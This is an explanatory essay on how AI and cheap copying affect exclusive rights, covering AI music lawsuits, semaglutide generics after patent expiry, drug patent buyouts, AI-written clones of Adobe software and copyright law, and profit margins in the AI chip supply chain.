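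A federal court ruled against the Internet Archive in 2023, and an appeals court agreed in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The appeal judges accepted that the Archive was not lending for profit. But they held that its scans served the same purpose as the publishers' own e-books, and that libraries would have little reason to pay for licences if the practice spread. The ruling covered the Archive's ordinary lending as well as the emergency programme. So a library needs the publisher's permission to lend a scanned book, even if it keeps the printed book's natural limit of one reader per copy.

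### When making the song is cheap too

Napster made songs cheap to copy, but someone still had to write and record them. Suno and Udio, two AI music generators, produce a complete song with vocals from a short written description. By February 2026 Suno had more than two million paying subscribers, according to its chief executive.

In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio for training their models on recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both firms the following month. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026) reports that Suno released new models in September 2026, developed with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno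 retired its old models the same day, as it had agreed to do in its settlement with Warner.

Suno has also capped the number of songs its subscribers can download each month. Another download costs Suno very little, so the cap is an artificial limit, much like the one on library e-books. The cap also keeps some AI songs off streaming services, where they would compete with the labels' own music for the same pool of money. Udio has added copy protection to the AI-generated songs it streams, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026).

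Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. Their first case concerns 560 recordings, and their second covers more than 60,000. Suno admits taking audio from YouTube for training, but claims fair use and accuses the labels of extending an unlawful monopoly. An early ruling on fair use is unlikely, since the deadline for motions that could decide the first case is 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

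Courts elsewhere have favoured the owners. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, won a copyright case against Suno in Munich in July 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that in September a US appeals court rejected a fair use defence by Ross Intelligence, an AI company that had copied protected material for its training data. Ross had built a legal search tool, however, so the decision may not settle the matter for software that composes new songs.

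### A right in one's own identity

Copyright protects particular songs and recordings but not a musician's general style. On 31 August 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a proposed class action against Suno that relies not on copyright but on state laws that let people control the commercial use of their name and likeness.

According to *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026), the musicians suing Suno say it has encoded their identities in its model, so that a user can call up a well-known artist by typing a name. Suno replies that its software converts names into genre descriptions, such as "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock" for "Duran Duran". The musicians say users can get around this by putting spaces between the letters of a name.

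Suno also argues that naming an artist to describe a sound is protected speech, and that Congress chose not to give anyone ownership of a style. It says allowing the claim would create "a shadow state law IP regime". Houghton (2026) reports in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* that the judge has since declined to dismiss the case, and that the Chicks and 15 other artists have joined it. The ruling lets the suit continue but does not decide whether the musicians will win.

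If they win, AI music firms may need permission from performers as well as from labels. That would give performers something to sell even if they had signed away their recordings. Requiring this permission could also make more things scarce than copyright does, depending on how closely a song may legally imitate an artist's sound. Heirs are interested too. Elvis Presley's estate sued Suno in November 2026 over his name, image and likeness, as well as copyright (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*).

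### Who gains from a licensed catalogue

The labels gain most directly, because they own the recordings and can license them to the AI companies they have sued. Most of the terms are confidential, so it is hard to say how much the labels receive. Their bargaining power depends on whether AI companies can build music generators without their recordings. Suno says it trained its new models without any data from Universal or Sony. If that is true and subscribers are satisfied, no single catalogue is essential. Universal and Sony dispute Suno's claim, arguing in their second suit that the company found a roundabout way to train the new models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

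Performers may get much less. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the session musicians who played on them. Houghton (2026) explains in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* that the union's contract requires labels to notify it of any "new use" of a recording and negotiate payment. The labels reply that the contract sets no rate for AI, so the two sides should settle the matter through bargaining, not in court. Houghton writes that the labels keep all the proceeds, but their contracts with featured artists may well entitle those artists to a share.

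Some deals give artists a choice. In September 2026 Universal licensed its music to the AI audio company ElevenLabs for a service that will let fans remix songs. The service will use only music by artists who opt in, and Universal has promised them fair compensation, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). A star can refuse and lose little, but a session guitarist on the same track may have no say in whether it is used.

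The AI companies that get licences may also gain. If courts decide that training requires permission, a new firm will have to pay to license a catalogue before it can sell its first song, while Suno already has partners and subscribers.

Streaming services can also change who gets paid, without any court ruling. NPR quotes the entertainment lawyer Krystle Delgado, who fears that AI songs will drown out human-made music because both are paid from the same pool of money. AI songs take money from that pool only if they attract listeners or fake plays, since services pay by plays. On 4 December 2026 YouTube said it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from its subscription payouts. *Suno Backs YouTube AI Payout Cut, Plans Human Badge* (Boles, 2026) reports that Suno's chief executive endorsed the change three days later, even though it may cost some of his subscribers money.

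## Semaglutide before and after its patents expired

Semaglutide is a drug for type 2 diabetes and obesity that the Danish company Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic and Wegovy. It imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and curbs appetite. Novo's core patent expired in India on 20 March 2026, but its protection in the United States and much of Europe lasts until 2031 or later. Competing firms can therefore sell copies in some countries but not in others.

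### What a month's supply costs to make

Barber, Gotham and colleagues (2024), in *Estimated Sustainable Cost-Based Prices for Diabetes Medicines*, estimated what GLP-1 drugs would cost if many firms competed to supply them. They started with the price of the active ingredient, using records of international shipments from 2016 to March 2023. They then added the cost of turning it into a finished medicine, the injection device, packaging, transport, a profit and an allowance for tax. They calculated each estimate for both a large producer in a competitive market and a smaller producer with higher costs or margins.

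The estimates for the whole class run from $0.75 to $72.49 a month, and those for injectable semaglutide from $0.89 to $4.73. The top figure is for semaglutide tablets. The body absorbs little of a swallowed dose, so a patient takes about 315 milligrams a month as tablets, compared with 3.3 by injection. The estimate for injections assumes an average dose of 0.77 milligrams a week, about a third of the full weekly dose of Wegovy. The estimate also leaves out the cost of discovering and testing the drug.

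At the start of 2026, Novo's US list price was about $1,000 a month for Ozempic and $1,350 for Wegovy. Few buyers pay that much, because insurers negotiate rebates and people paying for themselves could get most doses for about $350. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, has negotiated a price of $274 from January 2027, still 58 times the higher estimate of $4.73.

### India after 20 March

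Before the patent expired, the research firm Pharmarack expected more than 40 companies to launch over 50 brands, according to Pharmacy Business' *Semaglutide patent expiry in India to trigger a wave of cheaper generics*. At least six companies launched on the first day. The starting prices below come from ThePrint's *Rs 325–4,200/month* (2026) and, for Natco and Wegovy, from Bloomberg's *Ozempic Copies at $14 in India as Novo Patent Expires* (2026).

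| Seller | Form | Rupees a month |
|---|---|---|
| Natco | Vial | 1,290 |
| Glenmark | Vial | 1,300 |
| Alkem | Disposable pen | 1,800 |
| Sun Pharma (weight-loss brand) | Pen | 3,600 |
| Dr Reddy's | Pen | 4,200 |
| Novo (Ozempic) | Pen | 8,800 |
| Novo (Wegovy) | Pen | 10,480 |

Natco's vial costs about $14 a month, roughly an eighth of the price of Wegovy. Patients have to draw the drug into a syringe themselves, and Natco planned to charge more than three times as much for an injection pen. Even the vial's price is about three times the higher estimate of production cost, partly because it also has to cover distributors, pharmacists and marketing.

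Novo responded within two weeks. It cut the price of Wegovy's starting dose by 48% and Ozempic's by 36%, though the average cuts across all doses were 27% and 24% (Sharma, 2026, *Novo further cuts semaglutide prices as generics enter India*).

Sales rose from 114,000 units in February to about 434,000 in September, according to Business Standard's *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry* (2026). Their value rose more slowly, from 480 million to 1.13 billion rupees, so the average price per unit fell 38%, from about 4,200 rupees to 2,600. Generics made up 74% of the September units. The remaining 113,000 or so were Novo's, which nearly matched total sales in February. Novo therefore seems to have lost more from cutting its prices than from losing customers. Most of the generics went to new buyers.

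Growth then slowed. Sales jumped 88% in April but were flat in August, and by November Business Standard's *Indian drugmakers take generic semaglutide battle to overseas markets* (2026) was reporting high stocks of unsold drugs. Most Indian health insurance policies exclude obesity treatment, so patients must pay even 1,290 rupees a month themselves. Sales of Mounjaro, a newer, patented rival from the US company Eli Lilly, reached 12.56 billion rupees in the year to August, making it India's best-selling GLP-1 medicine, according to Free Press Journal's *Mounjaro Becomes India's Top-Selling GLP-1 Drug*. Many buyers evidently do not regard cheap semaglutide as a full substitute for it.

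There are also fewer independent suppliers than brands. In July Dr Reddy's found that some batches did not meet specifications because of a problem with the active ingredient. Torrent, another Indian company, then had to recall its own pens because Dr Reddy's had made them (IANS, *Torrent Pharma recalls select Semalix injection batches*, 2026). Dr Reddy's did not resume commercial supplies until 30 November (Reuters, *India's Dr Reddy's resumes commercial supplies of semaglutide*, 2026).

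### Canada's unpaid fee

Novo Nordisk lost its core semaglutide patent in Canada, the drug's second-largest market, because it did not pay a C$250 annual fee due in 2019. The patent office gave it a year to pay C$450, which included a late charge, and warned that a lapsed patent could not be revived. Novo still did not pay, according to Ma (2025), in *Novo Nordisk is losing Canadian patent protection on a blockbuster drug*.

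Novo says this was not a mistake. It may have wanted to escape the control of a Canadian board that limits the prices of patented medicines, a motive that Reddie & Grose's *A Key Ozempic Patent Lapses in Canada* (2025) discusses. But keeping the patent would also have entitled Novo to an extension until 2028, and two more years without competition would have been very valuable, since Canadian pharmacies sold C$2.5 billion of Ozempic in 2024. Novo's payment record also looks muddled. Brunet & Co's *The Semaglutide Story* (2025) notes that Novo paid the 2017 fee, received a refund and paid again late, and was also late in 2018. An administrative error seems at least as likely as a plan.

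Competitors could not enter immediately after the lapse, because Novo also had data exclusivity, which bars a regulator from approving a copy that relies on the original company's trial results for a set number of years. Canada's eight-year term ended on 4 January 2026. Health Canada, the regulator, approved the first generic, from Dr Reddy's, on 28 April and was still reviewing eight others, according to its *Canada becomes the first G7 country to approve a generic version* (2026). It approved one from the Canadian company Apotex days later, and both reached pharmacies in May.

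Apotex priced its generic semaglutide at about a third of Ozempic's price, according to Global News' *Generic semaglutide to hit Canadian pharmacies this week at lower cost* (2026). Generics later sold for about C$100 a month, but Science-Based Medicine puts their combined sales by the end of June at only C$16 million, compared with C$1.49 billion for Ozempic in the first half of the year. The generics had been on sale for only about six weeks, and public and private insurers needed time to add them to their lists of covered drugs. Novo was also offering patients coupons.

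Manufacturing problems slowed the generics further. Dr Reddy's recalled eight lots because of an impurity, according to Health Canada's *Semaglutide Injection*. Apotex recalled a lot that could deliver 2 milligrams instead of 0.25 or 0.5, according to Health Canada's *Apo-Semaglutide Injection*. In October Dr Reddy's still considered the Canadian market short of generic competition. Canada had only a few sellers six months after exclusive rights ended, whereas India had a price war within a day.

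### Why protection lasts longer elsewhere

A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. Novo filed for its core patent in March 2006, but the United States did not approve Ozempic until December 2017, so trials and review had used up nearly 12 of those years. Many rich countries extend protection to make up for some of that time, but India does not. The European Union allows up to five extra years, which moves semaglutide's expiry from March 2026 to March 2031. US law can extend protection to as much as 14 years after approval, or December 2031 for semaglutide, and testing a drug in children can add six months.

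Secondary patents may keep competitors out for longer. These cover features such as a formulation, a dosing schedule or an injection pen, rather than the active ingredient. Novo has filed more than 100 patents related to semaglutide worldwide, according to Brunet & Co, and some of its Canadian pen patents last until at least 2033. Critics call this practice evergreening. Its defenders point out that a better pen is also an invention, and that a rival may still copy the original drug and use a different pen.

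How much a secondary patent delays competition depends partly on procedure. In Canada, a company that has listed a patent on an official register can trigger an automatic delay of up to 24 months by suing a generic maker. Novo had listed none of its semaglutide patents, and the generics went on sale despite the pen patents. The original maker of insulin glargine, an older diabetes drug, was better prepared. Barber and colleagues count more than 70 secondary patent filings on the drug in the United States. After the patent holder sued, one company there dropped a copy that the regulator had already approved.

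### HIV drugs in 2001

In 2000, a year's treatment with the standard combination of three HIV drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000, far more than most patients in Africa could afford. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. Competition among Indian manufacturers then brought the price below $100, and by 2023 international donors were paying less than $45 for a newer and better combination.

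Cipla could do this because Indian law at the time allowed patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. World trade rules required India to change that law by 2005. Indian companies could therefore copy HIV drugs within a few years of their invention but had to wait until 2026 to sell semaglutide in India.

Countries that do grant patents on medicines can issue a compulsory licence, which lets someone else make a patented product without the patent owner's consent, usually in return for a royalty. In 2007 Brazil was paying the US company Merck $1.59 a pill for the HIV drug efavirenz. Merck offered to lower the price to $1.10, but Brazil issued a compulsory licence and imported Indian copies at about $0.45. India issued its first such licence for a medicine in 2012, to Natco, the company that now sells the cheap semaglutide vial. Natco charged about 8,800 rupees a month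 for a cancer drug that the German patent owner, Bayer, had sold for 280,000.

Governments have issued few of these licences, partly because the United States and drug companies have put pressure on countries that use them. But threatening to issue one can be enough to lower prices. Brazil won large discounts on HIV drugs in 2001 by preparing to issue licences. Even when prices were low, someone had to pay, and millions of people in Africa got treatment because donors such as the Global Fund and the US government paid for it.

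### What the high price pays for

The companies that copy semaglutide did not have to find out whether it works. Novo cites about 50 trials, including one with more than 17,000 patients that found a 20% reduction in heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. Dr Reddy's tested its copy on 312 people. If copies had been legal from the start, Novo would have paid for the large trials and its competitors would have sold the drug at a price that covered only a small trial like Dr Reddy's.

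Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so if each attempt costs $100 million, one success has to earn back about $1 billion. In 2016, the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues used confidential figures from drug companies to estimate that an approved drug costs $2.6 billion on average, including failures and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. A 2020 study by Olivier Wouters and colleagues, based on public accounts, found a median of about $1 billion.

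Ozempic and Wegovy brought in about $28 billion in 2024 alone, many times either estimate. These sales do not prove that the patent is too generous, because investors cannot tell in advance which drug will succeed. Only about a third of the drugs launched in the United States in the early 1990s earned back the average cost of development. A company that could keep only ordinary profits from its successful drugs could not cover its losses on the others.

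Lower expected revenue reduces drug research, but economists disagree widely about how much. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn estimated in 2004 that a 1% larger market brings about 4% to 6% more new drugs. Pierre Dubois and colleagues put the figure at 0.23% in 2015. The Congressional Budget Office predicted that a 2022 US law letting Medicare negotiate some drug prices would prevent about 13 of the 1,300 new drugs expected over 30 years. If the lower estimates are right, rich countries could shorten patent protection somewhat and lose few drugs. Ending it would be a much larger change than any of these studies examined.

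The case for high prices is weakest in poor countries. In 2001 Africa accounted for about 1% of the world's drug sales, so cheap HIV drugs there did little to reduce the companies' research budgets.

### Prizes and patent buyouts

A government could instead pay inventors directly and let anyone make the drug. In the worked example with a unit cost of 2, the single seller made a profit of 2,401 and buyers gained 1,200.5. If the government bought the patent for 2,401 and let anyone use it, buyers would gain 4,802. After paying for the patent through their taxes, they would have a net gain of 2,401, twice what they gained under the single seller.

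A government that wants to buy a drug patent has to decide what to pay. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an auction in which companies bid for the patent and the government uses their bids to estimate its value. The government usually buys the patent at that price and lets anyone use it. It adds a premium because a useful drug is worth more to the public than to its seller. In a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder gets the patent instead, so companies have a reason to bid seriously.

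Governments have little experience with full buyouts. The best-known example is from 1839, when France gave pensions to Louis Daguerre and his late partner's son in return for an early method of photography, which it then published. The method spread quickly, but it already worked when France bought it, so this one success is weak evidence about whether buyouts would pay for risky research.

Australia has tried something close to a buyout with drugs for hepatitis C. In 2015 it agreed to pay manufacturers about A$1 billion over five years for all the drugs its patients needed. Each additional patient added almost nothing to the drug bill, so the government had no reason to ration treatment. More than 30,000 people began treatment in the first year, up from a few thousand a year. The companies kept their patents and could still charge high prices elsewhere.

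In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation also promised $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumonia vaccines for poor countries, provided that manufacturers accepted a low long-term price. The vaccines have since reached well over 100 million children. But they were already in late development in 2009, so the scheme is better evidence that such promises can expand supply than that they can lead to new inventions. To pursue a prize for an early-stage drug, companies would also have to trust that a government would still pay ten years later.

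### Cheaper discovery and the same trials

Using AI to make semaglutide more cheaply would do little to lower its price. If AI cut the production cost of the injectable drug from $4.73 a month to nothing, and the whole saving were passed on, Medicare's monthly price of $274 would fall by less than 2%. AI may do more to lower the cost of finding new drugs.

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. In September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that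 regulators normally require before approval. Human trials began around the start of 2022, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would bring the total time in testing to about eight years.

DiMasi estimates that work before human trials accounts for about $1.1 billion of the $2.6 billion. If AI cut that by 90%, an approved drug would still cost about $1.6 billion. Choosing better candidates might save more. If one in five succeeded instead of one in ten, companies would run half as many trials for each approval. A 2024 review of drugs discovered with AI found that 80% to 90% passed the first phase of human trials, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% passed the second, which is about average. Few had got that far, so the second figure could easily change.

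Cheaper drug discovery will not by itself lower prices, because a patent lasts just as long on a drug that cost little to find. Competition from more rival drugs might lower them. Novo's US prices for people without insurance coverage fell well before any generic was legal there, partly because Eli Lilly was selling a competing molecule. AI could help companies find many more such molecules, but each would need its own trials.

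Even a ban on patents for molecules designed by AI would not immediately open the market to generics, because the company that paid for the trials would still have data exclusivity. For a typical new drug, this lasts five years in the United States and ten in the European Union. Canada's data exclusivity rule alone kept generic semaglutide off the market for almost six years after Novo stopped paying to maintain its patent.

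## Free AI-written copies of Adobe's software

Companies that wanted to copy semaglutide had to wait for exclusive rights to run out, but software copyright does not stop a rival from writing a new program that does the same job as an existing one. The main obstacle was the cost of writing it, and AI has reduced that cost sharply.

In early October 2026 the software engineer Brandon Thomas gave away imitations of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Premiere and Acrobat Pro. He built them with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released about two weeks earlier. The collection, called ArtCraft, is open source, so anyone may read, use and change the code. Guadamuz points out in *Recreating Adobe* (2026) that outsiders do not know how much of it Claude wrote and how much Thomas directed.

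### What testers found

Thomas says Adobe's cancellation fees prompted the project. According to TechSpot's *Software is over*, customers who left certain annual plans early had to pay half of their remaining payments. At $70 a month, someone who left after four months would owe $280. The US government sued Adobe over these fees in 2024. Adobe settled in March 2026 for $150 million, half of it in free services, and denied wrongdoing.

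At launch, Thomas promised to match Adobe completely within a month. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that he then told programmers on Hacker News the project was nowhere near ready. The project's roadmap rated it 45% ready for real work, with 2,300 to 4,100 hours of AI agent work remaining. If an agent cost $50 an hour, the remaining work would cost at most $205,000, whereas Adobe spends roughly $4 billion a year on research and development. But developers often underestimate how long the last part of a project will take.

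Early testers found the programs fast but unfinished. The reviewer in Tedium's *What ArtCraft's Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) was editing an image within minutes and could imagine making a small magazine with the tools. But the colour pickers and secondary menus were rough, and the InDesign copy could not find his fonts until he installed an update. When Downes tried the Lightroom copy for *Software is over* (2026), it failed to import the raw files from a Nikon camera and offered him the compressed JPEGs instead. The import failure alone would rule it out for many professional photographers. Other users doubted that the programs were safe to install, according to Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude*.

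Thomas kept expanding the project anyway, and by 13 October he had added copies of Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones*.

Adobe had apparently not sued, replied in public or cut its prices by mid-November. Any effect on sales is unknown, since Adobe normally publishes its autumn-quarter results in mid-December. In June, before ArtCraft appeared, it reported strong earnings and raised its forecast, although investors doubted that users of its free AI tools would become paying customers, according to Tech Times' *Adobe Freemium AI Strategy* (2026).

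### What software copyright protects

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine code, which a computer can run. Copyright protects both versions, as well as artwork such as icons, but not what the program does. If Photoshop has a brush that blurs an image, a rival may write its own code to produce the same blur.

Three cases show roughly where courts have drawn the line:

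- In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), a US appeals court held that the menu commands of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet were a method of operation, which copyright does not cover. The Supreme Court split evenly on the case, so the ruling stood.
- In *SAS v. World Programming* (2012), the European Union's highest court held that copyright in a program does not extend to its functions, its programming language or the format of its data files.
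- In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that Google had made fair use of about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming system. It did not decide whether copyright covered those lines in the first place.

A company that copies a program's functions may still have to show that it did not copy the code. It can do this with a clean-room reimplementation. One team studies the original and writes a description of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description alone. If a few lines match, the second team cannot have copied them, and they probably match because there are few ways to do the job.

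In the early 1980s Compaq and then Phoenix Technologies used this method on the BIOS, the built-in program that starts an IBM personal computer. Phoenix sold its version to other manufacturers, and IBM lost control of the market it had created.

### A clean room with an AI in it

ArtCraft describes its programs as clean-room reimplementations, based on public specifications and on watching how Adobe's software behaves. Its Photoshop copy, for example, uses Adobe's published description of the PSD file format.

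Claude learned to program from existing code, and Thomas cannot check what that code included. Having one copy of Claude write the description and another write the program would not solve this problem, because both copies had the same training. When Guadamuz asked Claude about this, it answered that it cannot always tell whether its code resembles something from its training. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but Thomas cannot get a firmer assurance from anyone else.

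Adobe keeps its current source code secret, so Claude probably never saw it. Code from open-source rivals is more likely to cause legal trouble. GIMP, a free image editor, has a licence that lets anyone reuse its code, but only if they release the resulting program on the same terms. If Claude reproduced long passages of that code, GIMP's programmers might have a better claim against ArtCraft than Adobe would.

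How Thomas studied the originals also matters. Leong (2026), in *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite*, describes the work as reverse engineering. The term can mean only watching what a program does, but it can also include decompilation, which reconstructs readable code from machine code. If an AI read Adobe's decompiled code and then wrote the replacement, it would be doing the work of both teams, and the process would no longer count as clean-room development.

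However, the law does not require a clean room. To win a copyright case over its code, Adobe would have to show that ArtCraft had copied protected parts of it. ArtCraft's code is public, so Adobe can search it for matches.

### Commercial games rebuilt from the finished program

Video game fans have gone further than Thomas says he did. They decompile old games to run them on new machines, fix faults or add features. Volunteers write source code and revise it until the compiled result matches the original byte for byte. A team of fans needed nearly two years to do this for *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI agents for the same work, which suits agents because a computer can check every attempt, as TechSpot explains in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026).

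These projects are on weaker legal ground than a clean-room copy because they aim to reproduce the original program exactly. In 2021 the publisher Take-Two sued fans who had released reconstructed code for two *Grand Theft Auto* games. Many projects leave out the art and music and require players to supply their own copy of the game, so the publisher can still sell the game even though the code is freely available.

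On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists followed one another's progress in reverse engineering video games, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). Lemley's argument for weaker exclusive rights relies partly on people who create for enjoyment. Much of these hobbyists' enjoyment came from solving a hard puzzle together, and AI made the puzzle easy.

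### What new code does not replace

The free image editor GIMP dates from the 1990s, and the design company Canva now gives away Affinity, a well-regarded alternative to Photoshop and Illustrator. Yet Adobe's revenue reached about $24 billion in 2025, so its customers must have been paying for something besides working code.

Habit is part of the explanation, because someone who has used Photoshop for ten years works faster in it than in a program with different menus. Rao notes in *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation* (2026) that earlier free alternatives often have a learning curve. ArtCraft tries to remove Adobe's advantage by copying its layout. If the copies become reliable, they may therefore threaten Adobe more than GIMP did.

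File formats can keep customers from switching even when the law lets rivals copy them. A designer who sends a magazine to the printer needs every page to open exactly as she left it, and a copy of the software that opens pages correctly 99% of the time could ruin an issue. Adobe publishes the PSD specification, but a company that keeps its format secret or changes it often makes it harder for rivals to copy. Business software is even harder to leave because it may contain years of a customer's accounts or medical records, which must still be moved safely to a new system, however cheap its code is.

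Adobe also has legal controls that apply even if nobody copies its code. Its trademark stops anyone else from calling an image editor Photoshop. A patent can cover a technique, so a rewritten program that uses the technique can still infringe. However, US courts have struck down many software patents since 2014 for claiming abstract ideas.

A software licence can forbid things that copyright law allows. SAS lost to World Programming in Europe but won about $79 million from it in the United States, where the courts found that World Programming had obtained a SAS licence by deception and broken its ban on reverse engineering. Under EU law, a licence cannot stop a lawful user from studying how a program behaves. Adobe's terms also restrict reverse engineering, so Thomas could face a contract claim in an American court even if his code is entirely original.

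Support is scarce simply because somebody has to do the work. A film studio with a deadline wants to know who will fix a fault the same night. ArtCraft plans to pay for maintenance by selling access to AI image and video models.

### Westlaw and the control of data

When a product depends on AI, the training data may be harder to replace than the code. The appeals court ruling against Ross Intelligence concerns this kind of data.

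Judges' opinions are free for anyone to use. Thomson Reuters employs editors to write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in those opinions, and sells access to them through Westlaw, its legal research service. Ross wanted to build a competing tool, but Thomson Reuters would not license its material. Ross instead trained its system on questions and answers that a contractor had prepared from the headnotes. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* explains that lawyers who used the tool typed in a question and received passages from court opinions, not headnotes.

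The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross meant to compete directly and used them for a very similar purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that this was the first US appellate decision on whether training an AI can be fair use.

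Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a phrase if there are very few ways to express its idea. A headnote that closely follows a judge's statement of the law has little room for originality, so protecting it may come close to protecting the law itself.

The ruling strengthens companies that own edited data and want to keep competitors from training on it, though its reach is uncertain. The court stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test its reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision also leaves court opinions open to everyone, so a new competitor could have an AI write fresh summaries of them for far less than paying editors. Westlaw's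 headnotes can hold back competitors only while such substitutes are worse. A company whose data comes from its own customers, such as records of what they clicked or bought, may have a more lasting advantage, because a rival cannot recreate that data from public sources.

### Who owns code that an AI wrote

US copyright law protects only works that have a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture whose owner said an AI had made it on its own. The Copyright Office generally does not consider someone the author of what an AI produces just because they wrote the prompts. People can still have rights in the parts they write themselves and in how they select and arrange the rest.

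If Claude wrote part of ArtCraft and Thomas only asked for it, that part probably has no copyright. Adobe could then copy it into Photoshop and ignore ArtCraft's open-source licence, because nobody needs permission to copy code that has no copyright. Thomas could still be sued, because a work without copyright can infringe someone else's.

The same rule affects commercial companies whose programmers now rely on AI. They can respond by keeping their source code secret, running their programs on their own servers so customers never receive a copy, and writing restrictions into contracts. So the rule could put more code in the public domain while giving companies more reason to hide it.

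### Overcharging and the reward for the original

Adobe raised the US price of its full suite from about $60 to $70 a month in 2025. If its company-wide averages apply, roughly $8 of that $70 pays for serving the customer, $37 pays for development, marketing and administration, and $25 is operating profit. Critics say Adobe can charge this much because customers cannot easily leave. Tedium likens ArtCraft to Robin Hood, complaining that Adobe made subscriptions the only real option, kept raising prices and ignored Linux users. On this view, even a mediocre free copy is useful because it limits what Adobe can charge, as illegal downloads limited the price of music.

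The opposing view is that Thomas could copy Photoshop quickly only because Adobe had spent more than three decades learning what a good image editor should do. If anyone can copy a successful program within weeks, companies may stop paying for that kind of work.

Whether a free copy causes the original developer a loss depends on how soon it appears and how much the program cost to develop. Suppose a new program costs 1,000 to develop and would earn a single seller 2,401, spread evenly over ten years. The developer needs a little over four years to recover the cost, and loses about 760 if a free copy ends its earnings after one year. If AI also cuts the development cost to 100, the developer recovers it in five months and would still make a profit if the copy appeared after one year.

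AI has probably reduced the cost of copying software more than the cost of inventing it. Someone who copies a program can test each part against the finished original, as the game fans do, while the first developer has to discover what customers want and pay for the ideas that fail. The objection therefore has some force for unusual or risky programs, but less for Photoshop, which recovered its early costs long ago.

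The IBM case suggests that copying doesn't have to stop progress, since personal computers improved quickly after the BIOS copies appeared. But much of the profit then went to Microsoft and Intel, which controlled the operating system and the processor. The makers of AI models could end up in a similar position. ArtCraft relies on an AI model for its code and plans to support itself by selling other models, and AI companies restrict the copying of their models. Adobe also depends on AI companies a little, having announced in April that customers could use tools from Photoshop and Illustrator inside Claude (Adobe, 2026).

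## Chips, memory and access to AI models

AI companies may win some of the money that software firms lose, but they pay much of it to their suppliers. Only a few companies design or manufacture the chips that run AI models, supply their memory, or build the machines that print their circuits. Three of these suppliers currently keep more than half of their revenue as operating profit. OpenAI, one of the largest sellers of AI models, loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue.

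### From the customer to the chip factory

OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 40% to 33% in 2025, according to *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. So 67 cents of each dollar customers paid went on running the models, and most of that went to the cloud companies that own the data centres. If 40 of those cents paid for hardware from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, Nvidia would keep about 30 as gross profit and spend about 10 on manufacturing, memory and other parts. The 40 cents is a guess, but the split is based on Nvidia's actual gross margin.

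The table gives the position at each step. Most of the market shares come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Undated margins are for the third quarter of 2026, except Nvidia's, which are for the quarter ending 25 October.

| Step | Market share | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Top firm: 19% of use on one platform | OpenAI: 33% gross (2025) |
| Cloud computing | Top three firms: 63% | Amazon: about 35% operating (2025) |
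| AI chip design | Nvidia: about 86% | 74.8% gross |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC: about 90% of advanced packaging | 66.4% gross |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix: about 57% | 80% operating |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML: 100% | About 53% gross (2025) |

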